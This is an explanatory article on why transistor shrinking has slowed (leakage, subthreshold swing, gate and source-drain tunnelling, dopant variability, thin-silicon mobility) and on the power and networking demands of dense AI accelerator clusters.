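# Physical limits to transistor miniaturisation, and power and interference in dense AI accelerator clusters

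## How transistors and AI clusters work, and what scaling used to deliver

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large training cluster connects tens of thousands of them or more. For roughly half a century, chips improved largely because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. Shrinking them further has become slow and expensive. Very small transistors leak current when they are off, and electrons tunnel through layers a few atoms thick. Thinner wires have more resistance, and the machines that print the patterns are close to the limit of what their light can resolve.

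Clusters face different physical problems. A single accelerator can need around a thousand amperes at less than a volt, and nearly all the power it draws turns into heat. Fast signals fade as they travel between chips and interfere with neighbouring signals. When thousands of chips pause together, the load on the electricity grid can drop by tens of megawatts within seconds.

These limits are real, but how much they slow AI down also depends on how far better chip design, shorter number formats and more spending can increase computing power. Judging the effect of the limits requires knowing what smaller transistors used to provide, which depends mostly on how a transistor uses power.

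### The transistor and its power

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. Current passes between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short stretch of silicon called the channel. A thin insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. The gate voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier in the channel, which starts to conduct properly at a level called the threshold voltage. An n-type transistor turns on when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor turns on when it is low.

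CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the standard way of building logic, pairs n-type and p-type transistors. The simplest CMOS circuit is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Its p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, its n-type transistor connects the output to ground, and one input controls both. A low input turns on the p-type transistor and pulls the output high, while a high input turns on the n-type transistor instead, pulling the output low. Once the input has settled, one of the two transistors is off, so no steady path runs from supply to ground, and ideally current flows only while the output is changing.

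That change takes energy because the output wire, and the transistors it feeds, store charge as a capacitor does. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws energy CV² from the supply. Half of this becomes heat in the p-type transistor during charging, and the other half becomes heat in the n-type transistor when the output later falls back to zero. Older logic made only of n-type transistors drew current even when it wasn't switching. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) puts the saving from the move to CMOS in the 1980s at more than thirtyfold, while *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) puts it at about tenfold for a whole processor.

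Adding up all the circuits on a chip gives its power:

P = αCV²f + V·I_leak

Here P is the chip's power in watts, C is the total capacitance of its circuits, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The activity factor α is the fraction of the capacitance that charges up in an average cycle; it depends on the circuit design and the work the chip is doing. I_leak is the total current that flows through transistors that should be off. The first term is switching power and the second is leakage power.

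Reducing voltage is the most effective way to save power, because voltage is squared in the first term. Cutting V by 10% reduces switching power by 19%, while cutting f by 10% reduces it by only 10%. But a lower voltage also makes the transistors slower.

### Moore's law and the names of nodes

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but past some point too many chips come out defective. So at any time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975.

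Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines and spaces had contributed a factor of about 32. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less area on isolation between components. He thought this cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this two-year version.

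Even in the early years, smaller dimensions were only part of the reason component counts grew. How fast a chip runs or how hot it gets can't be inferred from its component count alone.

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a node and names it with a length, which used to be the length of the transistor's gate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, engineers began finding other ways to raise density and performance around 2000, but the industry kept shrinking the number. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had gates 26 nm long. By then the number had "absolutely no meaning", as the Intel veteran Paolo Gargini put it in *The Node Is Nonsense*, because it matched no relevant dimension on the chip.

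A more useful measure is the contacted gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. At the 2 nm node it is about 48 nm, according to figures from the Belgian research organisation imec in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The same article lists a wider pitch for Intel's 18A (50 nm), whose name suggests 1.8 nm, than for N3 (45 nm), an older "3 nm" process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Node names are labels for a generation, so dividing one by another doesn't reliably show how much anything shrank.

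### Dennard scaling, and one shrink worked through

Dennard scaling, described in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), reduces every dimension of a transistor and its voltages by the same factor. The electric field inside the device, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same, so the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one. It also switches faster and uses just enough less energy to keep the power per unit of chip area constant. Moore had made the basic point in 1965, in response to the worry that a crowded chip would overheat.

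A transistor's dimensions usually shrink by a factor of 0.7 from one generation to the next. Its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was, so about twice as many transistors fit on the same chip. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7. Voltage and current also fall to 0.7. Circuit delay is proportional to CV/I, the charge to move divided by the current that moves it, so it falls to 0.7 as well and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.

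The energy of one switching event, CV², falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34, of its previous value. Because the clock is faster, power per transistor falls only to 0.49 of its previous value. Area also falls to 0.49, so power per unit area is unchanged.

If the voltage stays fixed, CV² falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, and the faster clock cancels that reduction. Each transistor then draws as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many fit in the same area. The table compares the cases, leaving out leakage and assuming the same activity factor throughout.

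| Quantity after a 0.7 shrink | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching event | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

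In the ideal case, a chip of the same size has twice the transistors running 1.4 times as fast, giving nearly three times the raw capacity for the same power. If the voltage and power budget are both fixed, the National Research Council points out, the designer can use only half the chip at the higher speed, so capacity grows by a factor of only 1.4. Moore's law can continue at full pace in both cases, but only the first delivers the full gain in computing without extra power.

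### How the free increase ended

Real chips never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. Horowitz and colleagues show that processors stayed at 5 V through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, to remain compatible with the other parts in a system. CMOS had saved enough power to make this possible. Voltage then fell roughly in step with feature size until the 130 nm generation, at the start of the 2000s, and barely fell after that. *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors from Stanford's VLSI Research Group, shows a slower decline before the stall, closer to the square root of feature size, but the stall still begins at about 130 nm.

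This happened because transistors need a lower threshold voltage to stay fast at a lower supply voltage, and each cut in the threshold multiplies the current that leaks through them when they are off.

By then designers had already used up much of their thermal margin. They had been raising clock frequency by about a factor of two per generation, though faster transistors alone accounted for only a factor of 1.4. They got the rest by dividing the work into shorter stages, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. *CPU DB* shows that between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, feature size shrank 16-fold, voltage fell fourfold and clock frequency rose 200-fold. Capacitance per unit area rises as features shrink, so by the power equation, power density should have risen by a factor of 16 × 200 / 4² = 200. The measured increase up to 2005 was about 32-fold. Savings such as clock gating,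 which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip, account for the difference. Even so, processors had reached about 130 W, which the National Research Council gives as the practical limit for air cooling.

Clock frequencies then nearly stopped rising. Transistor counts kept growing, and designers had to find ways to get more work out of each joule. Making a single processor faster was a poor way to save energy. According to figures cited by the National Research Council, a Pentium 4 is about six times as fast as Intel's older i486 when both are built in the same technology, but it draws 23 times the power, so each instruction uses roughly four times as much energy.

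Several slower processors, or cores, on one chip can do the same work as a single fast one with less power. If two units at half the clock frequency replace one unit running at 1 V, the slower clock allows a lower voltage, say 0.8 V. Together the two do the same amount of work, and their switching power is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8², or 64% of the original. They need twice the silicon area, but that area was available because transistors were still shrinking in line with Moore's law.

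Small cores also make better use of that area. Under a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a core's speed grows only with the square root of its number of transistors. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) applies the rule to a budget of 150 million logic transistors. Six large cores, each with a throughput of 1, give a total of 6. Thirty cores a fifth of the size each run at about 0.45 of a large core's speed and give a total of 13. Using more cores helps only if the task can be divided among them, and much ordinary software is hard to divide.

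Specialisation goes further, because a general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to handle instructions and move numbers in and out of storage. A circuit built for one calculation can skip most of that and pass each result directly to the unit that needs it next. Borkar and Chien put the gain in energy efficiency at 50 to 500 times in some cases. The National Research Council found a gain of about a thousandfold for fully specialised chips over general-purpose ones in comparable technologies. An AI accelerator cannot achieve the full gain because it has to remain programmable. But neural networks consist largely of multiplications of big matrices, which involve a great many small multiplications that are independent of one another and follow the same pattern. This makes them very well suited to a chip with many slow, simple, identical units.

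### From the chip to the grid

Developers apply the same logic outside the chip. If one accelerator cannot run much faster, they use more of them, connected in a cluster.

The smallest level of an AI cluster is the die, a single piece of silicon with billions of transistors on it. A package holds one or more dies and, a few millimetres away, stacks of memory chips, because memory elsewhere on a circuit board could not deliver data to the accelerator fast enough. These packages now consume kilowatts. Several packages sit in a tray, a flat metal chassis that also holds ordinary processors, network adapters and voltage converters. Trays slide into a rack, a cabinet with shared power, cooling and switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack with 72 GPUs in 18 trays, and it draws about 120 kW. Rows of racks fill a hall, where optical fibres link them and pumps circulate coolant. The grid connection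 is a substation outside the hall, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can distribute. A thousand racks like Nvidia's hold 72,000 GPUs and draw about 120 MW, not including the cooling plant.

Training an AI model is harder to spread over many sites than running a search engine, whose queries are largely independent of one another. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many thousands of small steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

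A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs several times as much again for intermediate quantities. A single accelerator has a few hundred gigabytes of memory at most, so developers divide the model over, say, 64 chips. Each chip then computes only part of many of the matrix products. The chips have to combine these partial results before the next layer of the network can begin, and they do this many times within a single step.

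To speed up training, developers also run many copies of the divided model at once, each on its own share of the training data. Each copy calculates changes to the parameters, and the copies must average these changes before any of them can start the next step. In this example, each chip holds about 31 gigabytes of proposed changes, at two bytes per parameter. In the common method of averaging, chips pass partial sums around a ring, and each chip sends almost twice that amount, about 62 gigabytes. This takes about 1.25 seconds per step over a network link of 400 gigabits per second. Developers overlap as much of this traffic as they can with calculation, but a chip that runs out of work has to wait, and one slow chip or faulty link can delay all the others.

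Because distance and bandwidth matter a great deal, builders put the chips that exchange the most data as close together as they can. This makes the racks dense and concentrates a lot of current and heat in a small space.

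## Why a transistor leaks when it is made smaller

Supply voltage stopped falling in the early 2000s because a transistor never turns off completely. In the off state, the energy barrier in the channel is only a few tenths of an electronvolt (eV) high, so some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over it. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains across a potential difference of one volt.) Making the transistor smaller adds more kinds of leakage, because a nearby drain lowers the barrier and electrons can tunnel through a thin gate insulator or a very short channel.

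### Thermal leakage and the voltage floor

The electrons in the source have a range of energies, and the share with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E falls as exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is 0.026 eV, so raising the barrier by 0.06 eV cuts the flow of electrons tenfold.

The gate voltage usually has to change by more than 0.06 V to do this. The channel sits between two capacitances: C_ox, across the gate insulator, and C_d, across the layer of silicon under the channel that the gate's field has emptied of mobile charge. The gate voltage divides between them, so changing it by V_g moves the barrier by only qV_g/(1 + C_d/C_ox), where q is the charge of an electron. Below the threshold voltage, the current therefore follows

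I ∝ exp[qV_g / (kT(1 + C_d/C_ox))]

For the current to change tenfold, the exponent has to change by ln(10), or about 2.3. Solving for the gate voltage gives the subthreshold swing:

S = ln(10)(kT/q)(1 + C_d/C_ox)

At 300 K, ln(10)(kT/q) is just under 60 mV. Better design can bring the last factor close to 1, but not below 1 in a conventional transistor. *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002) takes 1.3 as a reasonable upper limit for this factor, which gives a swing of about 80 mV. Modern transistors have a slightly lower swing. A nanosheet transistor that IBM described in 2017 had a swing of 75 mV, according to the measurements that Mendez, Cariker and colleagues (2026) used to test their simulations in *Gate-Drain Leakage Enhanced by Drain-Induced Dielectric Barrier Lowering*.

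With a swing of 60 mV, lowering the threshold by 120 mV raises leakage a hundredfold. If a designer halves the supply from 0.7 V to 0.35 V and keeps the threshold at a third of the supply so that the transistors stay fast, the threshold drops by almost 120 mV. Switching energy falls to a quarter, but leakage current rises about 90-fold and leakage power about 45-fold. If leakage used to account for 5% of the chip's power, it would now use more than twice as much power as the whole chip did before.

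Taur worked out a similar budget for a chip with 100 million transistors at 100 °C, where the swing is wider and lowering the threshold by 0.1 V raises leakage about tenfold. To keep the total to a few amperes, each transistor could leak a few hundredths of a microampere on average, so the threshold had to stay at about 0.2 V or more. Fast logic needs a supply around three times the threshold, and after allowing for the operating conditions, Taur expected the supply to level off near 1 V. Better gate control has since allowed about 0.7 V. But the largest accelerators now have more than a hundred billion transistors, and at Taur's leakage per transistor they would leak thousands of amperes, more than their total current draw today.

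Designers ease the trade-off between speed and leakage by mixing transistors with different threshold voltages on one chip. They put fast, leaky transistors in the circuits that limit clock speed and slower, less leaky ones nearly everywhere else. They also cut power to idle blocks.

CMOS can also work at far less than 0.7 V if speed doesn't matter. *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling* (Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, 2004) gives 36 mV as the ideal minimum for an inverter, and about 48 mV for the technology studied, whose swing was around 90 mV. Below the threshold voltage, circuits slow down exponentially and leak throughout the longer calculation. In a simulated chain of 50 inverters, total energy was lowest at 200 mV and rose again below that. The floor near 0.7 V is therefore a compromise between speed and leakage, and a designer who can accept a slower clock can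 go below it.

### Why channels became thinner

The formula for the swing assumes that only the gate affects the barrier. In a short transistor, the drain is close enough for its electric field to reach through the channel and lower the barrier on the source side. Engineers call this drain-induced barrier lowering. In IBM's 2017 device, raising the drain voltage from 0.05 V to 0.7 V effectively lowered the threshold by 32 mV. At a swing of 75 mV, that multiplies the leakage by about 2.7. The effect grows exponentially as the channel gets shorter, and the swing also gets worse.

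How short is too short depends on a distance called the electrostatic scaling length, which for channels more than a few nanometres thick is approximately

Λ ≈ √(ε_ch t_ch t_ox / ε_ox)

Here t_ch and t_ox are the thicknesses of the channel and the gate insulator, and ε_ch and ε_ox are their permittivities, which measure how strongly each material responds to an electric field. The drain's influence decays exponentially over a distance on the order of Λ. In *Scaling Theory of Two-Dimensional Field Effect Transistors*, Suryavanshi, English and colleagues (2021) cite about 3Λ as the usual minimum channel length and found about 3.5Λ in their own simulations.

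Silicon's permittivity is about three times that of silicon dioxide, the traditional gate insulator. With 1 nm of silicon dioxide and a channel 20 nm thick, Λ is √(3 × 20 × 1), or 7.7 nm, so the shortest usable channel is about 23 nm. Thinning the channel to 5 nm reduces Λ to 3.9 nm and the shortest usable channel to about 12 nm.

In the older planar transistor, the channel is the top layer of a thick piece of silicon, so t_ch is the depth to which the gate's field clears mobile charge. Adding more dopants (impurity atoms that supply charge) makes this layer shallower but also raises C_d, and with it the swing. Taur thought planar transistors with a carefully shaped dopant profile could reach a channel length of 20 nm at room temperature.

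The FinFET, which Intel introduced at its 22 nm node, avoids the conflict by turning the channel into a narrow upright fin with the gate on three sides. The fin's width is now the thickness that matters, and the gate controls nearly all of the silicon. In a nanosheet transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Manufacturers stack several sheets because a single thin sheet carries too little current. Lockhart de la Rosa and Kar, who run logic research at imec, attribute both changes of shape to short-channel effects.

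Packing transistors closer together can weaken the gate's control of the channel. imec has proposed a "forksheet", in which an insulating wall lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together but takes away the gate on one side of each sheet. After chipmakers worried about losing control of the channel, imec revised the design so that the gate partly wraps around that side too. In simulations, removing 5 nm of the wall to make room for the gate raised the drive current by about 25%.

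Thinning the channel eventually stops helping. Suryavanshi and colleagues found that the square-root formula fails for channels thinner than about 4 nm, where most of the drain's field reaches the barrier through the gate insulator rather than the channel. With a gate on both sides of the channel, Λ then settles at about four thirds of the insulator's physical thickness. A channel 5 nm long would therefore need an insulator thinner than 1.1 nm, no matter how thin the semiconductor was.

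### Tunnelling through the gate insulator

Electrons behave partly as waves, and these waves decay exponentially inside a barrier. If the barrier is thin enough, some electrons pass through it even though they lack the energy to go over it. This is called tunnelling, and the gate insulator was the first part of the transistor where it became a serious problem.

Taur estimated that a chip with 0.1 square centimetres of gate area could tolerate about an ampere of gate leakage in total, which set a minimum thickness of 1.0 to 1.5 nm for silicon dioxide. Lowering the supply voltage would have done little to reduce the leakage, because the current through layers this thin depends only weakly on voltage.

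Intel reached that limit at its 90 nm node in 2003, with an insulator 1.2 nm thick, or about five atoms (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007, *The High-k Solution*). Gate leakage had risen roughly a hundredfold in two years, and Intel kept the same thickness for the 65 nm node.

Chipmakers reduced tunnelling through the gate insulator by switching to a material with a higher dielectric constant (k), its permittivity relative to a vacuum. The gate acts on the channel through the insulator's capacitance, which is proportional to k divided by thickness. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9 and hafnium oxide about 20, so a 3 nm film of hafnium oxide has the same capacitance as about 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide (3 × 3.9/20), but electrons have to tunnel through the full 3 nm. Hafnium oxide's lower energy barrier, about 1.6 eV against 3 eV, makes tunnelling easier, but the extra thickness reduces it by more.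 Machine Design's *Plugging leaky nanocircuits* (2007) reported that Intel's new material cut leakage more than tenfold.

It took years to make the new insulator work. Bohr and colleagues found that their early films trapped charge at uneven surfaces, so test devices behaved differently each time they charged up. Depositing the film one atomic layer at a time solved that. But the transistors were slow, because vibrations in the insulator scattered electrons in the channel, and hard to switch on, because the insulator reacted badly with the silicon gate. Intel had to replace the silicon gate with metal, using a different metal for each type of transistor, before it could start production in 2007.

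Gate tunnelling still matters, but now mostly near the drain. Mendez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories simulated IBM's nanosheet device with a fully quantum-mechanical model. At positive gate voltages, gate leakage was several orders of magnitude smaller than the current between source and drain. At negative gate voltages, current from gate to drain became the largest leak, because a high drain voltage also lowers the insulator's barrier. Using a thicker insulator on the drain side, or replacing the hafnium oxide there with silicon dioxide, would reduce this leak without weakening the gate's control of the channel.

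### Tunnelling from source to drain

The barrier in the channel has no such remedy, since its length is the very thing that manufacturers want to reduce. For a rectangular barrier, the probability that an electron tunnels through is roughly

T ≈ exp(−2L√(2mφ)/ħ)

where L is the length of the barrier, φ is its height above the electron's energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The effective mass m describes how readily an electron accelerates inside the crystal. Light electrons tunnel more easily. Reasonable values for silicon are m = 0.2 electron masses and φ = 0.3 eV, and with these the exponent is about −2.5 for every nanometre of length. Each nanometre removed makes tunnelling about 12 times as likely.

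At 300 K, about one electron in 100,000 has enough thermal energy to cross the same 0.3 eV barrier (exp(−0.3/0.026) ≈ 10⁻⁵), whatever the barrier's length.

| Barrier length | Tunnelling probability | Compared with thermal leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | negligible |
| 10 nm | 10⁻¹¹ | about a millionth |
| 7 nm | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1/400 |
| 5 nm | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 40% |
| 3 nm | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 60 times as large |

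On this estimate the two kinds of leakage are equal at about 4.6 nm, but the figure is only approximate. A real barrier is rounded, and the drain voltage tilts it. Electrons with some thermal energy meet it partway up, where the remaining barrier is lower and thinner, so many cross by a mixture of the two routes. The barrier can also be longer or shorter than the gate, depending on how far dopants have spread from the source and drain. Comparing the two probabilities directly also assumes that both kinds of leakage draw on the same supply of electrons.

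Full simulations support the general picture. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, modelled silicon wires atom by atom. The wires were 3.8 nm across, with gates of 7, 5 and 3 nm, and their effective mass was varied by straining the silicon and changing the direction of the wire. With a 5 nm gate, most of the off-state current tunnelled through the barrier when the mass was 0.178, but most of it went over the barrier when the mass was 0.948. This is consistent with the simple formula, which gives a tunnelling probability of about 10⁻¹² at 5 nm for the heavier mass.

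Heavier electrons are slower, though, so they carry less current in the on state. In the same simulations, the best electron mass increased as the gate got shorter, and at 3 nm the heaviest electrons were best. The strain that manufacturers were using at the time makes electrons lighter, so it becomes a disadvantage below about 8 nm. Tunnelling makes a 3 nm transistor worse but not impossible. With a 0.5 V supply, the best simulated 3 nm wire still carried more than 10,000 times as much current when on as when off.

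The rectangular estimate understates tunnelling for longer gates. Mendez and colleagues simulated a 12 nm gate on a 5 nm sheet, for which the table gives negligible tunnelling, and found that tunnelling became the main source-drain current once the gate voltage fell below −0.1 V. That is just outside the normal operating range of 0 to 0.7 V, but much closer to it than the simple formula predicts, probably because of the electrons that cross near the top of the barrier. They regard source-drain tunnelling as the harder of the two tunnelling problems for gates under 10 nm.

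Manufacturers rarely publish their gate lengths. IBM's device had a 12 nm gate at a pitch of 44 nm, and Intel has used 18 nm as the reference length in its recent research. At the 2 nm node, the 48 nm gate pitch also has to hold a metal contact and the insulating spacers between it and the gates, so gates in production are probably between 12 and 18 nm long. Thermal leakage still dominates at that size in normal use. Source-drain tunnelling would become a limit if the industry made gates much shorter, but it has not caused the slowdown so far.

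### Single atoms and very thin silicon

Transistors this small also differ from one another, because they contain so few atoms of some kinds, such as dopants. An older planar channel 100 nm long and 100 nm wide, doped to a depth of 30 nm at a concentration of 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, contains about 300 dopant atoms. That number varies randomly by about 17, or 6%, from one transistor to the next.

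The nanosheet device that Mendez and colleagues modelled has a channel 12 nm long, 5 nm thick and 30 nm in total width. At their doping level of 5 × 10¹⁷ per cubic centimetre, the channel holds 0.9 dopant atoms on average. If the atoms land at random, about 41% of such channels contain none, 37% contain one, and the rest contain two or more. Manufacturers therefore try to leave the channel undoped and set the threshold voltage by choosing the gate metal. The source and drain still need very heavy doping, and a few of their dopant atoms can end up in the channel.

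Thickness matters at the same scale, because confining electrons in a thinner sheet raises their lowest possible energy and with it the threshold voltage. Mansoori, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Electron transport in a 1.6 nm-thick double-gated (100) silicon nanosheet*, calculated a band gap (the energy range that electrons in the crystal cannot occupy) of 1.40 eV for silicon four unit cells thick and 1.52 eV for three. One unit cell is about half a nanometre, or four layers of atoms. If about half of the 0.12 eV difference raises the electrons' lowest energy, the threshold moves by 60 mV and leakage changes tenfold.

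A large chip has so many transistors that even rare variations in threshold voltage matter. Suppose thresholds vary around their target with a standard deviation of 20 mV. Out of a hundred billion transistors, about a hundred would have thresholds more than 120 mV too low and leak over a hundred times as much as intended. These would add little to the chip's total power. But about as many would have thresholds more than 120 mV too high, and a circuit that depends on one of them may be too slow or fail at low voltage. Designers must either set the supply voltage high enough for such circuits to work or include spare circuits to replace them, so variability is one reason the supply voltage stays high.

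Very thin silicon also conducts poorly. Engineers measure this by mobility, the speed electrons reach per unit of electric field. Thick, pure silicon has a mobility of about 1,400 cm²/V·s at room temperature. Measurements collected by Mansoori and colleagues show a sharp drop in films thinner than about 3 nm. Earlier experiments found only 15 to 50 cm²/V·s in 1.6 nm films, while a more recent nanosheet transistor with a 1.5 nm sheet reached about 100 cm²/V·s.

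Their own calculation gives a mobility of 200 for a sheet carrying a realistic density of electrons. It leaves out charged defects and rough surfaces, which probably explains much of the gap. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about how the silicon's vibrations behave at its surfaces. Changing only that assumption gave mobilities from 160 to 1,060.

Low mobility hurts a short transistor less than you would expect from these numbers, because an electron crosses a 10 nm channel with few collisions. Mansoori and colleagues found that interactions with the insulator lower mobility but raise the top speed electrons reach in a strong field, and they expect the high-k insulator to do no harm overall. Still, thinning silicon much below 3 nm appears to bring little benefit. At a conference in 2024, Intel reported that silicon kept its mobility down to 3 nm and that drain-induced barrier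 lowering barely improved below 4 nm. Semiconductor Digest, summarising the results, called 3 nm "a practical scaling limit".

### Attempts to get past these limits

In the same work, Intel made nanosheet transistors with 6 nm gates, some of the shortest yet for silicon nanosheets. The gate pitch was 45 nm, close to that of chips in production. With silicon thinner than 4 nm, each volt on the drain lowered the barrier by no more than 100 mV, which is respectable for such a short gate. By the rectangular estimate, tunnelling at 6 nm is about 3% of thermal leakage, so it is not surprising that a device this size works.

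These were test devices with a single sheet instead of a stack. Gianfagna (2024), in *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM*, explains that a 6 nm gate leaves too little room for all the layers that normally set the threshold. Intel had to get close to the target threshold with the gate metal alone, and a commercial chip needs several different thresholds. Dopants spreading from the source and drain also weaken the gate's control and scatter electrons. A better doping process improved the response of an 18 nm device by 34%. A shorter gate allows more transistors on a chip only if the pitch shrinks too. Otherwise, it only lowers capacitance and leaves more room for the contacts.

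Another approach is to replace the silicon channel with a two-dimensional semiconductor, a crystal made of sheets about 0.7 nm thick. The best known are molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide. Their surfaces have no broken bonds, so they can be far thinner than silicon without losing as much mobility. Intel's 2024 results, also reported by Semiconductor Digest, include n-type molybdenum disulfide transistors with a gate that surrounds the channel. At gate lengths under 50 nm, these had a swing below 75 mV and carried more than 900 microamperes per micrometre of width. CMOS also needs p-type transistors, and the tungsten diselenide version was much worse, with a swing of 156 mV and a current of 132 microamperes per micrometre.

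The gate insulator in the n-type device was about 4 nm thick. For that thickness, the rule derived by Suryavanshi and colleagues gives a scaling length of 5.3 nm and a shortest practical channel of nearly 19 nm, so the thin channel does not yet allow a shorter transistor than silicon does. The channel's surface has no dangling bonds, which keeps it clean but also makes it hard to grow a thin, even insulator on it.

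A sub-nanometre gate would not remove the problem of tunnelling either. *Quantum Transport Simulation of Sub-1-nm Gate Length Monolayer MoS2 Transistors* (2024) simulates molybdenum disulfide transistors with ungated stretches of channel beside a tiny gate. When the ungated channel was about 2 nm long, the off-state current was still mostly tunnelling. Lengthening it improved the swing, mainly by widening the barrier. Above about 1.6 nm, a simple barrier model like the one above matched the full simulation well. Transistors reported to have gates shorter than a nanometre therefore have barriers considerably longer than that.

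Contacts are another weak point of two-dimensional semiconductors. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Ab Initio Transfer Length Method Simulations of Tunneling Limits in 2D Semiconductors*, calculated that n-type devices work best with one kind of metal on top of the sheet and p-type devices with a different metal at its edge, which would complicate manufacturing. In 2025 a group at Fudan University reported a simple 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors, running at kilohertz speeds. But according to Mansoori and colleagues, no two-dimensional material has yet combined the mobility, interface quality and process compatibility that production requires. Lockhart de la Rosa and Kar think these materials could be used at the A2 node, after silicon CFETs.

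Carbon nanotubes are similarly thin and carry more current. A team led by Peking University measured 2.45 milliamperes per micrometre in a dense array of parallel tubes, though with a 100 nm gate. A good interface between the tubes and the gate insulator has been hard to make.

None of these materials changes the 60 mV limit, which comes from the energies of electrons in the source. A tunnel transistor avoids this limit by filtering electrons by energy. Electrons tunnel into the channel from the source's valence band, a set of filled states with a sharp upper edge. No states lie just above that edge, so the source has no tail of high-energy electrons to leak. When the gate moves the channel's empty states out of line with the filled ones, the current can fall faster than tenfold per 60 mV of gate voltage.

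It is hard to get enough current through the switch when it is on, because all of the current has to tunnel. In 2016, researchers at Lund University reported a swing of 48 mV in nanowires made from compounds of indium, gallium, arsenic and antimony. At 0.3 V, the device delivered about 10 microamperes per micrometre, roughly a hundredth of what Intel's molybdenum disulfide transistor delivered at a higher voltage. Defects near the junction also let electrons cross in smaller steps, which blurs the sharp edge and worsens the swing. In an accelerator, such a transistor would have to save enough energy to justify a much slower clock and a new set of materials.

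Negative-capacitance transistors are designed to reduce the other factor in the swing formula, 1 + C_d/C_ox. They add a ferroelectric layer, a material with a built-in electric polarisation that the gate can reverse. Under the right conditions, this polarisation amplifies the gate voltage at the channel, as if C_ox were negative, and the factor drops below 1.

This has become less attractive because the gate in a nanosheet surrounds the channel and C_d is close to zero, so the factor in the formula is near 1 whatever the value of C_ox. Many reported swings below 60 mV also depend on the direction or speed of the voltage sweep, which makes them no use in logic that switches billions of times a second. The more practical result has been a better insulator. In 2022 a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, described a hafnium-zirconium oxide film 2 nm thick that made the whole gate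 stack electrically equivalent to 0.65 nm of silicon dioxide. This gives more current at the same voltage but does not change the thermal limit.

Only cooling lowers the limit directly, because the swing is proportional to temperature. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the ideal value falls from 60 to about 15 mV. Cooling also lets electrons move more freely and reduces the resistance of metal wires. Taur projected that it could extend planar CMOS from 20 nm to nearly 10 nm. In 2023, IBM reported that nanosheet transistors performed almost twice as well at 77 K as at room temperature.

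Refrigeration offsets much of the energy saved by cooling a chip to 77 K. Moving one joule of heat from 77 K to 300 K takes at least 2.9 joules of work, and practical machines need around 10. To break even on energy, a chip with the same capacitance would have to use about an eleventh of the switching energy, which means a supply of about 0.2 V instead of 0.7 V. The smaller subthreshold swing at 77 K could conceivably allow a threshold voltage low enough for this, but leakage would then be much more sensitive to variation between transistors. A threshold error of 20 mV roughly doubles leakage at room temperature but multiplies it by about 20 at 77 K.

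Cooling has almost no effect on tunnelling. At 77 K, a barrier of only 0.1 eV would hold thermal leakage to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, well below the room-temperature figure for 0.3 eV. But electrons tunnel more easily through a lower barrier, and at a length of 10 nm the tunnelling formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁷. A cooled chip that used a lower threshold to save power would therefore have a problem with source-drain tunnelling at about 10 nm, twice the length at which the problem appears at room temperature.

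## How chips still get denser: cell design, stacking and lithography

Gates have barely become shorter in recent generations, but chips still get denser. Designers build logic from standard cells, which are ready-made blocks, such as inverters, that all have the same height so they line up in rows. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch and the number of gates it needs. The industry commonly measures logic density by the area each gate takes up, which is the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height.

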